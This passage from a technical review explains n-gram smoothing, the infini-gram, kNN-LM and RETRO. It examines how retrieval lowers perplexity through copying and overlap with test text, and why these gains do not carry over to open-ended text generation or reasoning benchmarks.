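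The simplest method adds one to every count. *Nacrith* (2026), a text compressor that combines a neural language model with n-gram counts, does this for single-token frequencies. The method works badly for longer histories. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability of "economy" in the example would drop from 0.6 to 7/50,010, or 0.00014, because the 50,000 added counts far outnumber the ten real ones.

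Better methods also use shorter histories, which occur more often. Interpolation mixes the predictions from histories of several lengths. In Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the weights are the same for every history and add up to 1. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) likens this method to induction heads, the parts of a Transformer that continue patterns from earlier in its context. In *Nacrith*, a history seen n times gets a weight of n/(n + 5), and the shorter histories share the rest. A history seen five times therefore gets a weight of 0.5, and one seen 95 times gets 0.95.

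Absolute discounting, which *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) uses, subtracts a fixed amount d from every count above zero and passes the freed probability to the next shorter history h′:

p(w | h) = max(C(h, w) − d, 0) / C(h) + (d × N(h) / C(h)) × p(w | h′)

N(h) is the number of different tokens that have followed h. In the example it is 3, so with d = 0.75 the discount frees 3 × 0.75 / 10 = 0.225 of the probability. If "climate" has a probability of 0.02 after the shorter history "impact on the", its probability after the full history is now 0.225 × 0.02 = 0.0045. The loss on that word is then 5.4 nats instead of infinite.

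Back-off uses a shorter history only when the longer one has no count for the token. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) uses a version called stupid back-off, which multiplies the score by 0.4 for each token it drops from the history. If "climate" never followed "an impact on the" but followed "impact on the" in 5 percent of cases, its score is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. These scores don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities and can't be used directly to compute perplexity. Other versions lower the scores of tokens seen after the longer history so that all the scores add up to 1.

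### The longest match in a trillion tokens

Tables of counts grow quickly with n. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and that earlier models rarely went beyond n = 5. Its ∞-gram model has no fixed limit on n. It finds the longest ending of the current context that occurs anywhere in the corpus and counts what came next each time. If the last 15 tokens occur somewhere but the last 16 don't, it predicts from the last 15.

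Unlike ordinary back-off, the ∞-gram stops shortening the history as soon as the remaining history appears in the corpus, even if the true next token never follows it there. Its probabilities therefore add up to 1 without discounting, but many of them are zero.

Liu and colleagues find matches of any length with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", which start at letters 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. Sorting puts all occurrences of a string next to each other. To count "an", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, at letters 4 and 2, and gets two. Each step of a search rules out half the remaining entries, so searching a trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

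The corpus and its index together take up 7 bytes per token and can stay on disk. Counting how often a sequence occurs takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, whatever the sequence's length. Liu and colleagues built indexes for 5 trillion tokens in total, but used between 0.36 and 1.8 trillion in their perplexity tests.

On text from the Pile's validation set, the ∞-gram gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. Liu and colleagues call an estimate sparse when every occurrence of the matched text has the same continuation. Sparse estimates covered more than half of the tokens and were right 75 percent of the time.

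It is good at finishing common phrases, words that span several tokens, and names that have already begun, such as "Trinity College" after "Tr". It is worse at predicting the first token of a name, which more often requires knowing a fact.

Since some of its probabilities are zero, the ∞-gram has no usable perplexity of its own. Liu and colleagues instead mixed its predictions with those of neural models:

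p = λ × p∞ + (1 − λ) × p_neural

They used one weight λ for sparse estimates and another for the rest, both tuned to minimise perplexity on validation text. With the Pile's training set as the corpus, perplexity on its test set changed as follows:

| Neural model | Parameters | Alone | With ∞-gram | Fall in log loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 22.86 | 13.58 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 14.61 | 9.93 | 0.39 |
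| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 14.08 | 10.79 | 0.27 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 7.77 | 6.76 | 0.14 |
| GPT-J | 6.7 billion | 6.51 | 5.85 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 5.83 | 5.06 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 5.43 | 4.76 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2 | 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 | 0.10 |

Within each family, larger models gain less from the counts, presumably because they have already learned more of the same information. Training data also matters. The smallest GPT-Neo gains less than the largest GPT-2, although it has less than a tenth of the parameters. GPT-Neo's training data is the Pile, which is also the source of the counts.

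A larger corpus lowers perplexity further. When Liu and colleagues added RedPajama, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 fell to 4.42, compared with 4.65 for the 70-billion-parameter version without counts. The smaller model with its index would therefore rank above the larger one on a perplexity leaderboard.

Some of this gain depends on overlap between the corpus and the test text. Liu and colleagues removed any document that shared at least 80 percent of its 13-token sequences with the test data, but shorter shared passages remained. They also tested the 13-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles written after both corpora were complete. The same method lowered perplexity on these articles by about 5 percent at most, and not at all in one of the five months, compared with 19 percent on the Pile. The comparison is rough because Wikipedia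 is only one of the Pile's many kinds of text. When they chose the weight token by token, based on the length and frequency of the matches, the gains on new articles rose to between 3 and 17 percent.

Liu and colleagues found that adding the ∞-gram lowered perplexity, but their preliminary experiments suggested that it might not help a model write open-ended text and could even harm it. The ∞-gram sometimes predicts a completely irrelevant token, which makes the model go off topic. They conclude that the combined model is not ready to replace neural models.

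A neural network can also take counts as input, which lets it learn when to rely on them. For each position, Magnusson and colleagues look up the most frequent next tokens and add a weighted sum of those tokens' vectors to the network's input. This improved their models more than mixing at the output did. It lowered validation loss by as much as 46 to 89 percent more training computation would have. On the reference answers to task questions, the gain was worth only 6 to 56 percent more computation. (Developers can also train the stored vectors together with the network, as an n-gram memory.)

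### Similar contexts instead of identical ones

An n-gram match requires the same tokens in the same order. "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have nearly the same continuations, but they end in different words. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal et al., 2019) uses this example to motivate the kNN-LM, which looks for contexts that a neural network represents similarly.

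A trained network builds the datastore in one pass over a collection of text. Each position adds a key, which is the vector the network computes for the context so far, and a value, which is the token that came next. WikiText-103 yields 103 million key-value pairs, with keys of 1,024 numbers each.

To predict a token, the system computes the vector for the current context and finds the k nearest keys, usually 1,024 of them. Each neighbour then votes for its own value, and closer neighbours count for more:

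p_kNN(w) = Σ exp(−d/τ) over neighbours with value w, divided by Σ exp(−d/τ) over all neighbours

Here d is the distance between the two vectors, usually squared, and τ is a temperature that controls how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. The original kNN-LM had no temperature, which is the same as τ = 1. Suppose there are three neighbours, one at distance 1 with the value "honour" and two at distance 2 with the values "honour" and "celebrate". The probability of "honour" is 0.79 at τ = 1 and 0.68 at τ = 10, which is close to the two thirds it would get if all three neighbours counted equally.

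Finally, the system mixes this distribution with the network's own:

p = λ × p_kNN + (1 − λ) × p_LM

Khandelwal and colleagues found that λ = 0.25 worked best on WikiText-103. Perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training, even though the datastore contained only the network's training text. Mixing in an n-gram model instead improved perplexity by 0.2 points.

In one example, the test sentence says that a New Zealand rugby team had "a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". Several training sentences contain "impact on the", followed by "district", "game" or "development". An n-gram model that used only those three words would have to split its probability among the continuations. The nearest-neighbour search gave "development" a probability of 0.998 because one of the training sentences was about the same team.

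A larger datastore can make up for less training data. Khandelwal and colleagues trained one network on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and another on about 3 billion. The first had a perplexity of 19.59 and the second 15.17. When they gave the first network a datastore of the 3 billion tokens, its perplexity fell to 13.73.

### Why a few good matches are enough

Interpolation limits what a bad lookup can cost but sets no such limit on what a good one can gain. Take a token to which the network gives probability p and the neighbours give probability q. Mixing changes its probability from p to λq + (1 − λ)p, so its log loss falls by:

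ln(1 − λ + λ × q/p)

If the neighbours miss the token completely, q is zero and the expression becomes ln(1 − λ), whatever the value of p. With λ = 0.25, the loss then rises by ln(1/0.75), or 0.29 nats, and it can never rise by more. The gain, by contrast, grows with the ratio q/p, which is largest where the network was nearly certain of something else. The two kinds of case look like this:

| Network's probability | Neighbours' probability | Mixed probability | Fall in log loss, nats |
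|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2075 | 3.03 |
| 0.025 | 0.995 | 0.2675 | 2.37 |
| 0.124 | 0.998 | 0.3425 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0075 | −0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.675 | −0.29 |

A gain of 3.03 nats on one token outweighs the losses from ten complete misses, in which the neighbours give the right token no probability. If the neighbours provide that gain on one token in ten and miss completely on the other nine, the model has a net gain of 0.44 nats over the ten tokens. Its perplexity falls by about 4 percent, although the lookup has made nine of the ten predictions worse.

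The second and third rows of the table are real cases from Khandelwal and colleagues. The third is the rugby team. In the second, a test article describes how thousands of people gather every year on Anzac Day "to honour" those who fought at Gallipoli. The training set contains almost the same sentence, from "For Australians and New Zealanders the Gallipoli campaign" onwards, so the neighbours give "honour" a probability of 0.995, compared with the network's 0.025. The gain on that one word offsets the loss from eight complete misses, and the model needs only a near-copy of the sentence to get the word right.

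The asymmetry also explains how a component with infinite perplexity can lower the perplexity of a good model. The network always gives the right token some probability, so the lookup's zeros can raise the loss only by a limited amount, which depends on λ. When Khandelwal and colleagues used a datastore of books to adapt a network trained on Wikipedia, the best λ was 0.65. At that weight, a complete miss adds 1.05 nats to the loss on a token, but useful matches were common enough to outweigh the misses, and perplexity on the books fell from 34.84 to 20.47.

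The asymmetry does not hold when the model generates text. With λ = 0.25, one sampled token in four, on average, comes from the neighbours' distribution. A bad match that would add at most 0.29 nats to a token's loss in a perplexity test can put an irrelevant word into the text, and the model then has to continue from it. This may explain the odd mistakes Liu and colleagues noticed with the ∞-gram, which they mixed in the same way.

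### What the neighbours contribute

Surprisingly, a model gains from looking up its own training text. If the datastore holds nothing new, the benefit must come either from passages the network failed to memorise or from something other than the passages.

Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the first explanation in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* They removed from the datastore every sequence of eight or more tokens that also occurred in the evaluation text, together with the tokens around it. With the full datastore, the kNN-LM lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12. After the removal, it lowered perplexity only to 18.05, so about three quarters of the gain had depended on these shared passages.

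Filtering removed less of the gain on PG-19, a collection of books in which passages repeat much less often. The full datastore lowered perplexity from 50.95 to 43.93, and the filtered one lowered it to 44.97. Long shared passages therefore explain most of the kNN-LM's gain on WikiText-103 but not on PG-19. Drozdov and colleagues also found that the gain was largest when the nearest neighbour was very close, so they set λ according to that distance, which lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 to 15.50.

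In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) offer the other explanation. They noticed that the datastore resembles the last layer of an ordinary language model, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary and gives more probability to tokens whose vectors match the current context. The datastore does much the same with thousands of vectors per token. It also takes its context vectors from slightly earlier in the network, between the last attention step and the final feed-forward step.

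Xu and colleagues tested whether the earlier reading point was enough by replacing the datastore with a second output layer of ordinary size. They trained this layer on the same earlier vectors and mixed its predictions with those of the original layer. Their base model had a perplexity of 21.75. The kNN-LM lowered it to 19.10, and the second output layer lowered it to 20.35 without retrieving anything, which they put at 55 percent of the kNN-LM's gain. A second layer that read the same vectors as the original layer lowered it only to 20.69, so combining two different representations of the context seems to matter.

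Systems with large datastores use approximate search because finding the exact nearest neighbours takes too long. Xu and colleagues found that approximate search also lowered perplexity. In a version of the model that measured squared distances, perplexity was 19.17 with approximate search and 19.74 with exact search. They suspect that the imprecision keeps the lookup from fitting its own training text too closely. Choosing the right temperature improved perplexity by up to 3.7 percent in some settings.

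They also tried to replace the datastore with a copy of the network trained until it overfitted the training text. Mixing its predictions with the original's didn't help. Khandelwal and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with a network that had memorised its training text perfectly. It lowered perplexity by only 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 for the kNN-LM on the same validation text.

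Xu and colleagues' 55 percent doesn't necessarily conflict with the three quarters of the gain that disappeared when Drozdov and colleagues removed shared passages. The two shares come from different base models, and they need not add up to 100 percent, because a second output layer may improve some of the same predictions that a matching passage would. Together, the experiments suggest that a kNN-LM's lower perplexity comes partly from copying and partly from better use of what the network had already computed, neither of which has to involve working out anything new from the input.

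### Frequent tokens gain more than rare ones

Khandelwal and colleagues thought that the kNN-LM was most useful for rare patterns, such as names and facts, which would be a more valuable improvement than better guesses at common words. But their evidence consisted of individual examples. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) sorted tokens by frequency and found that the kNN-LM helped most with common ones.

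One experiment used the largest version of GPT-2 with a datastore built from WikiText-103, and re-split the corpus to put more rare tokens in the test set. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the retrieved neighbours gave the correct token a lower probability on average than GPT-2 did, and the gap was largest for tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times. For "FreeBSD", an operating system mentioned six times, the neighbours gave an average probability of 0.029 and GPT-2 gave 0.320. The neighbours did better on "song", which occurred 67,141 times, with 0.525 against 0.421.

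The search often fails to find rare tokens. When a token occurred fewer than ten times in the datastore, it was missing from all 1,024 neighbours more than half the time. Nishida and colleagues found that the stored vectors for rare tokens are widely scattered, with vectors for other tokens in between. Compressing the vectors to save space also distorts those for rare tokens more.

The study compares average probabilities, which don't always move with log loss. Suppose a rare token occurs twice. The network assigns it 0.01 the first time and 0.60 the second, while the neighbours assign it 0.50 and then zero. The neighbours' average is lower, at 0.25 against 0.305, but mixing the two with λ = 0.25 cuts the loss by 2.58 nats on the first occurrence and raises it by only 0.29 on the second. The kNN-LM could therefore lower the total loss on rare tokens even where its average probability is lower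 than the network's.

The overall figures still suggest that rare tokens limit the benefit. The kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 on the original test set but only from 17.30 to 15.68 on the new one, about a third of the original gain in nats. The new test set also shares fewer sequences with the datastore, so token frequency may not be the only cause.

### RETRO retrieves passages

The kNN-LM adds its neighbours' votes after the network has finished its own prediction, so the network can't interpret what the search has found. DeepMind's RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer) gives the retrieved text to the network itself. As Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, describe it, the system works in chunks of 64 tokens:

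1. BERT, a separate network that turns text into vectors, computes a vector for every chunk in the database. The database stores each chunk under its vector, along with the chunk that followed it in the original document.
2. When RETRO has processed a chunk of the current text, it searches for the stored chunks with the most similar vectors.
3. An encoder turns the retrieved chunks and their continuations into vectors, and RETRO can draw on these through extra attention layers while it predicts the next chunk.

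During training, RETRO leaves out neighbours from the same document, since their continuation could be the text it has to predict. Because RETRO stores one vector per chunk instead of one per token, its index can cover much more text. Indexing 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia takes 215 gigabytes, compared with 15 terabytes for a kNN-LM.

Retrieval lowered the loss at every model size that Borgeaud and colleagues tried, up to 7 billion parameters. On most parts of the Pile, their largest RETRO model had a lower loss than Jurassic-1, which has 178 billion parameters. The exceptions included a collection of mathematics problems, where RETRO did no better than a model of similar size without retrieval. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the retrieved passages didn't help there, and similar wording is of limited use when the numbers are different.

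The most dramatic result was on WikiText-103, where a larger database reduced the test perplexity as follows:

| Text available for retrieval | Tokens | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| A tenth of MassiveText | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| All of MassiveText | 1.79 trillion | 3.92 |

MassiveText is DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia articles. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the perplexity of 3.92 partly to contamination, because their filters missed copies of some WikiText-103 passages.

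To measure this leakage, Borgeaud and colleagues compared each chunk of test text with its ten nearest neighbours in the training data and found the longest sequence it shared with any of them. They then recalculated bits per byte using only the chunks below a given level of overlap. RETRO's advantage on WikiText-103 shrank as they tightened the limit, but remained even for chunks that shared no more than about eight consecutive tokens with a neighbour. RETRO also had an advantage on Wikipedia articles that people had written or heavily edited after the database was complete. They concluded that leakage accounted for only a modest part of the gain, and that RETRO could also generalise from what it retrieved.

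### Which tokens RETRO predicts better

A chunk that shares at most eight consecutive tokens with its neighbours can still contain many shorter matches. In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues therefore compared a RETRO model's loss on each token with retrieval on and off. They rebuilt the model themselves, with about 425 million parameters and a database of 52 billion tokens.

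A token's overlap is the length of the match with the retrieved text that ends at that token. The overlap is 0 if the token appears nowhere in the retrieved text, 1 if it appears there but the pair it forms with the previous token does not, and so on. The loss on tokens with an overlap of five was only 6 percent of the loss on tokens with no overlap, which suggests that the model had begun to copy.

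Retrieval lowered the total loss by 11 percent. The reduction was 42 percent on computer code from GitHub, where files repeat a great deal, and 3 percent on Wikipedia. Norlund and colleagues found that the gains came "almost exclusively" from tokens that also appeared in the retrieved text. On the remaining tokens, retrieval sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and it made predictions slightly worse overall. They concluded that RETRO was less able to combine retrieved information with its own than Borgeaud and colleagues had thought.

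The result is strong for long matches and weaker for short ones. If a retrieved passage says that Bizet wrote *Carmen*, a model that uses the passage intelligently will also predict a word that appears in it. A one-token overlap can therefore reflect either blind copying or a correct inference about which word to take. When four or five tokens in a row match, copying is the simpler explanation.

The study also used a small model and about 2.5 percent as much data as the original. Its version without retrieval was the same network with the retrieval layers removed, so it had been trained with retrieval. Norlund and colleagues point out that in the original experiments, a RETRO model with retrieval switched off performed almost the same as a model trained without retrieval.

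The same group, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), then tested the role of wording directly in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. The drop in perplexity from retrieval on each chunk had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the number of tokens the chunk shared with its neighbours, but only 0.33 with the similarity of their vectors, which are meant to capture meaning.

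If shared words matter most, a search that looks for shared words should lower perplexity further. Doostmohammadi and colleagues replaced the vector search with BM25, a standard search formula that scores passages by the words they have in common with the query and gives more weight to rare words. They changed only the search and left the trained network as it was:

| Retrieval method | Perplexity |
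|---|---|
| None | 14.00 |
| Vector similarity | 10.87 |
| Vector similarity, with the results re-ranked by BM25 | 10.46 |
| BM25 | 8.95 |

BM25 reduced the loss nearly 1.8 times as much as vector similarity did, measured in nats. The network's weights were identical in both cases, so the further fall in perplexity from 10.87 to 8.95 came entirely from passages whose wording was closer to the text. Doostmohammadi and colleagues measured only perplexity on supplied text, not whether such passages would also help a model write or answer questions.

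## Do those gains carry over to writing and reasoning?

A kNN-LM can generate text by choosing each new token from its mixed distribution. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether lower perplexity makes this text better. They used the smallest GPT-2, further trained on WikiText-103, with a datastore of the same training text. Retrieval lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6.

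They sampled 5,000 held-out passages, gave the model the first 100 tokens of each, and had it write the next 150, with and without retrieval. They did the same with TRIME, a model that learns to use retrieval during training instead of having it added afterwards.

| Measure | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with retrieval | TRIME | TRIME with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on supplied text (lower is better) | 14.8 | 12.6 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
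| MAUVE (higher is better) | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| GPT-3's perplexity on the output (lower is better) | 13.1 | 14.8 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
| Relevance to the opening (higher is better) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| Names shared with the real continuation (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Repetition (lower is better) | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The small rise in GPT-2's MAUVE depended on the sampling method. With another common method, which picks from the 40 most likely tokens, MAUVE fell from 0.807 to 0.793. The rise in GPT-3's perplexity isn't strong evidence of worse writing either, because repetitive text scores better on that measure and retrieval made the output slightly less repetitive. More surprisingly, retrieval didn't help the model mention the right people and places, though a datastore full of Wikipedia articles might be expected to.

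Three English teachers and editors then compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred the kNN-LM's text 49 percent of the time and plain GPT-2's 51 percent. They found 37 percent of the choices difficult. All three agreed on only 17 pairs, where about 11 would be expected by chance. Both versions made glaring mistakes. In plain GPT-2's text, a man born in 1584 was still alive in 1742, and in the kNN-LM's, a northbound road curved both northeast and northwest.

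With 135 judgements, the standard error of the preference is at least 4 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference in either direction, though probably not a large one.

### Most predictions got worse

Wang and colleagues found that retrieval raised the probability of the correct next token in 42 percent of cases and lowered it in the other 58 percent. For verbs, pronouns and adjectives, it helped less than 40 percent of the time.

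These figures are compatible with a lower perplexity because a bad lookup, weighted at λ = 0.25, can add at most 0.29 nats to a token's loss. The fall in perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 means the loss fell by an average of 0.16 nats per token. For that to happen, the 42 percent of tokens that improved must have improved by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 nats each on average, depending on how much the others worsened. Perplexity averages over tokens, but when the model writes, a good prediction in one sentence can't make up for a wrong word in another.

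Retrieval also became less reliable as the model wrote more. The neighbours' distribution spread over more tokens, faster than the network's own did, and the two increasingly disagreed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the search vector coming from text the model has written, which is less like the stored human text than a real article would be. They also suspect that retrieval makes it harder for the model to recover from a mistake, since a search based on a garbled passage may bring back more of the same, but they didn't test this.

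They had used weights that gave low perplexity, and suggested that a model should perhaps rely on retrieval only when the matches are very good. *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called NEST that does something similar, setting the weight for each token according to a measure of retrieval confidence. NEST can also copy a whole phrase from one document, whereas an ordinary kNN-LM may take consecutive words from unrelated documents.

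With Llama-2-Chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, NEST did better on most tasks than either the model alone or an ordinary kNN-LM. When the 70-billion-parameter model continued Wikipedia articles, NEST raised its score for word overlap with the real text by 42 percent. Some of that gain could come from retrieving the test articles themselves, because the datastore was a 2021 copy of Wikipedia and may have contained them. Still, the result suggests that Wang and colleagues' finding applies to one way of mixing in retrieved tokens, not to every way a datastore could help a model write.

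### Three models on 22 datasets

For reasoning, the broadest test comes from Geng, Zhao and Rush's *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024; published at NAACL 2025). They added retrieval from two datastores to three open models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The Wiki datastore held 610 million tokens, nearly three quarters of them from news and the rest from WikiText-103 and reviews. The Math datastore held 200 million tokens from 3,940 mathematics textbooks.

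Each datastore lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other kind:

| Model | Wikipedia text | Mathematics textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.63 | 7.90 |
| with Wiki | 9.74 | 8.75 |
| with Math | 11.33 | 7.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.70 | 5.36 |
| with Wiki | 9.32 | 6.03 |
| with Math | 10.37 | 5.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.72 | 5.64 |
| with Wiki | 9.29 | 6.41 |
| with Math | 10.49 | 5.59 |

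Geng and colleagues then ran 20 tasks. Nine, which they call memory-intensive, involve judging whether a review is positive, what a text is about, or whether one sentence follows from another. The other eleven require some reasoning. Geng and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps with memory and hurts reasoning.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. With the Wiki datastore, Llama-2-7B gained half a point on average over the nine tasks, and Llama-3-8B gained nothing. Llama-3-8B's largest gain was 7.1 points, or four more right answers, on an entailment test with only 56 questions, and it lost 9.4 points on another entailment test.

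One success also shows surface statistics at work. Llama-2 wrongly judged a film review that began "humorous, artsy, and even cute" to be negative. With the Math datastore it answered correctly, because the search found textbook sentences that continued with "positive" and "good", including one that explained how a study's data were coded. Geng and colleagues call the correct answer a coincidence.

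Most scores on the reasoning tasks fell, usually by very little. Here are six of the eleven, with the Wiki datastore:

| Benchmark | Llama-2-7B | With Wiki | Change | Change in Llama-3-8B | Change in Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.22 | 38.68 | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| GSM8K | 14.83 | 12.05 | −2.78 | −1.44 | +0.15 |
| BBH | 30.69 | 32.08 | +1.39 | −0.66 | −0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.81 | 38.31 | −3.50 | −0.94 | −0.26 |
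| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.00 | 56.20 | −0.80 | −2.00 | −1.40 |
| HotpotQA (combining two Wikipedia articles) | 22.72 | 22.53 | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.16 |

### How much of this is noise?

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so a score would change somewhat if the questions were different. For a score p (as a fraction) on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

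MMLU has about 14,000 test questions and BBH about 6,500. GSM8K has about 1,320, according to *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026). If Geng and colleagues used the full test sets, the changes for Llama-2-7B with the Wiki datastore compare with sampling error as follows:

| Benchmark | Change in points | Standard error of the change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.54 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
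| GSM8K | −2.78 | 1.33 | 2.1 |
| BBH | +1.39 | 0.81 | 1.7 |

The fall on MMLU could easily be due to chance. The fall on GSM8K probably isn't, but the evidence for that fall is only slightly stronger than the evidence that retrieval improved BBH. Geng and colleagues attributed a 0.15-point rise in Mistral's GSM8K score to randomness, and many of the falls in their tables are no larger than that.

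This estimate is probably too cautious because both versions of a model answer the same questions. If retrieval changes few answers, the two scores tend to rise and fall together, so the difference between them is less noisy. A fall of 2.78 points on GSM8K is a net loss of 37 problems. If retrieval had turned 87 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the standard error of the net loss would be about √137, or 12 problems, and the fall would be about three standard errors instead of two.

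Geng and colleagues give only total scores, so readers can't check this. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) handles the problem by repeatedly resampling the test questions and comparing both models on each sample.

The direction of the changes is more persuasive than the size of any one of them. Across 66 comparisons (eleven tasks, three models and two datastores), the score fell in 56, rose in 9 and stayed the same in one. The comparisons share questions and models, so they are far from 66 independent tests, but retrieval would seldom produce such a lopsided count if it were equally likely to help or hurt. With the Wiki datastore, the score fell by about half a point on average. These results are good evidence that this kind of retrieval doesn't improve reasoning, but weaker evidence that it does much harm.

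### The wrong text for the comparison

With the datastore, Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 10.63 to 9.74, while its score on GSM8K, a set of math problems, fell from 14.83 to 12.05. The same datastore raised perplexity on mathematics textbooks from 7.90 to 8.75, so perplexity on the more relevant text would predict the worse GSM8K score.

The Math datastore is a fairer test. It lowered perplexity on mathematics textbooks from 7.90 to 7.23, but the GSM8K score fell from 14.83 to 13.48. Predicting textbooks better therefore brought no visible gain in solving problems, though the drop is only about one standard error, too small to establish that it caused a loss.

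Geng and colleagues' tables also allow a rough equal-loss comparison, because three of their systems have almost the same perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| System | Wikipedia perplexity | Mathematics perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B with Wiki | 9.74 | 8.75 | 38.68 | 12.05 | 32.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.72 | 5.64 | 41.91 | 36.30 | 43.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.70 | 5.36 | 42.67 | 45.72 | 39.67 |

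With retrieval, Llama-2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as two newer models, but it remained far worse than them at arithmetic. An evaluator who looked only at Wikipedia perplexity would have had no reason to prefer any of the three. Also measuring perplexity on mathematics would have ranked them correctly for GSM8K, so some of the failure comes from the choice of test text rather than from perplexity itself.

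### The right answer among the neighbours

Geng and colleagues found several patterns in the mistakes that retrieval introduced. When a question required two facts from different places, the search tended to find words that fitted only one of them. It also confused similar contexts and favoured names common in the datastore. In arithmetic, it found numbers that fitted the wording but had nothing to do with the sum.

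One BBH question asks how many musical instruments someone has, given three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. One of the three models, possibly Llama, correctly answered 11 without retrieval but answered 10 with it. Two of the retrieved passages that continued with "10" were about the completion time of a set of tasks and the number of strings of a given length. A number fit in both passages, as it did in the answer, but nothing in the datastore could supply the correct number.

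The weight λ might be the cause, since Geng and colleagues had tuned it for perplexity and then used the same value on every task. They therefore searched for the value that gave the highest probability to the correct answers on a small set of examples from OpenBookQA and HotpotQA. The search started at 0.5 and ended near zero.

A short calculation shows what that result means. Let p be the network's probability for a token of the correct answer and q the neighbours' probability for it. Raising λ slightly above zero changes the average log probability of the correct tokens by about:

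λ × (average of q/p − 1)

So retrieval can help, at any weight, only if q/p averages more than 1. On ordinary text, a few near-copies with very large ratios are enough to raise the average above 1, but these two sets of questions evidently had too few. The search covered only one datastore and used the same weight for every token, so it doesn't rule out gains from a system like NEST, which varies the weight.

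The datastore might also have lacked the answers. To test this, Geng and colleagues built new datastores that contained the test questions together with their answers, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. This is deliberate contamination, and it should make the tasks trivial for a system that uses what it finds:

| Benchmark | Perplexity alone | With oracle retrieval | Score alone | With oracle retrieval |
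|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 255.76 | 9.41 | 55.80 | 95.60 |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 | 8.91 | 23.64 | 46.40 |
| HotpotQA | 158.26 | 8.15 | 25.14 | 49.85 |

The HotpotQA score doubled, which is a large improvement, but about half the available credit was still missing. (Geng and colleagues score written answers by the words they share with the correct one, so 49.85 doesn't mean that exactly half the answers were wrong.)

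Interpolation can explain much of this. A perplexity of 8.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.12 for each token of the right answer, up from 0.006. That greatly reduces log loss, but another token may still be more likely. Suppose the network gives a wrong name a probability of 0.6 and the right name 0.05, and every neighbour is followed by the right name. With λ = 0.2, the right name rises to 0.24 and the wrong one falls only to 0.48. The loss on the right name drops by 1.57 nats, but a model that outputs its most likely token still gives the wrong answer.

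On OpenBookQA, the software only has to compare four listed answers. Each may start with a very low probability, so even a small weight can put the right one far ahead, which is probably why the score reached 95.60.

Geng and colleagues regard the oracle scores as an upper bound on how well a kNN-LM can reason. The scores are better read as a bound for this way of combining retrieval with the network's predictions, in which the correct answer is somewhere among as many as 2,048 neighbours and the retrieval weight is too small to change the result when the network strongly favours another answer. The two main datastores were also small. Geng and colleagues think larger ones would be unlikely to improve reasoning, though they don't rule it out.

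### A village where retrieval helped

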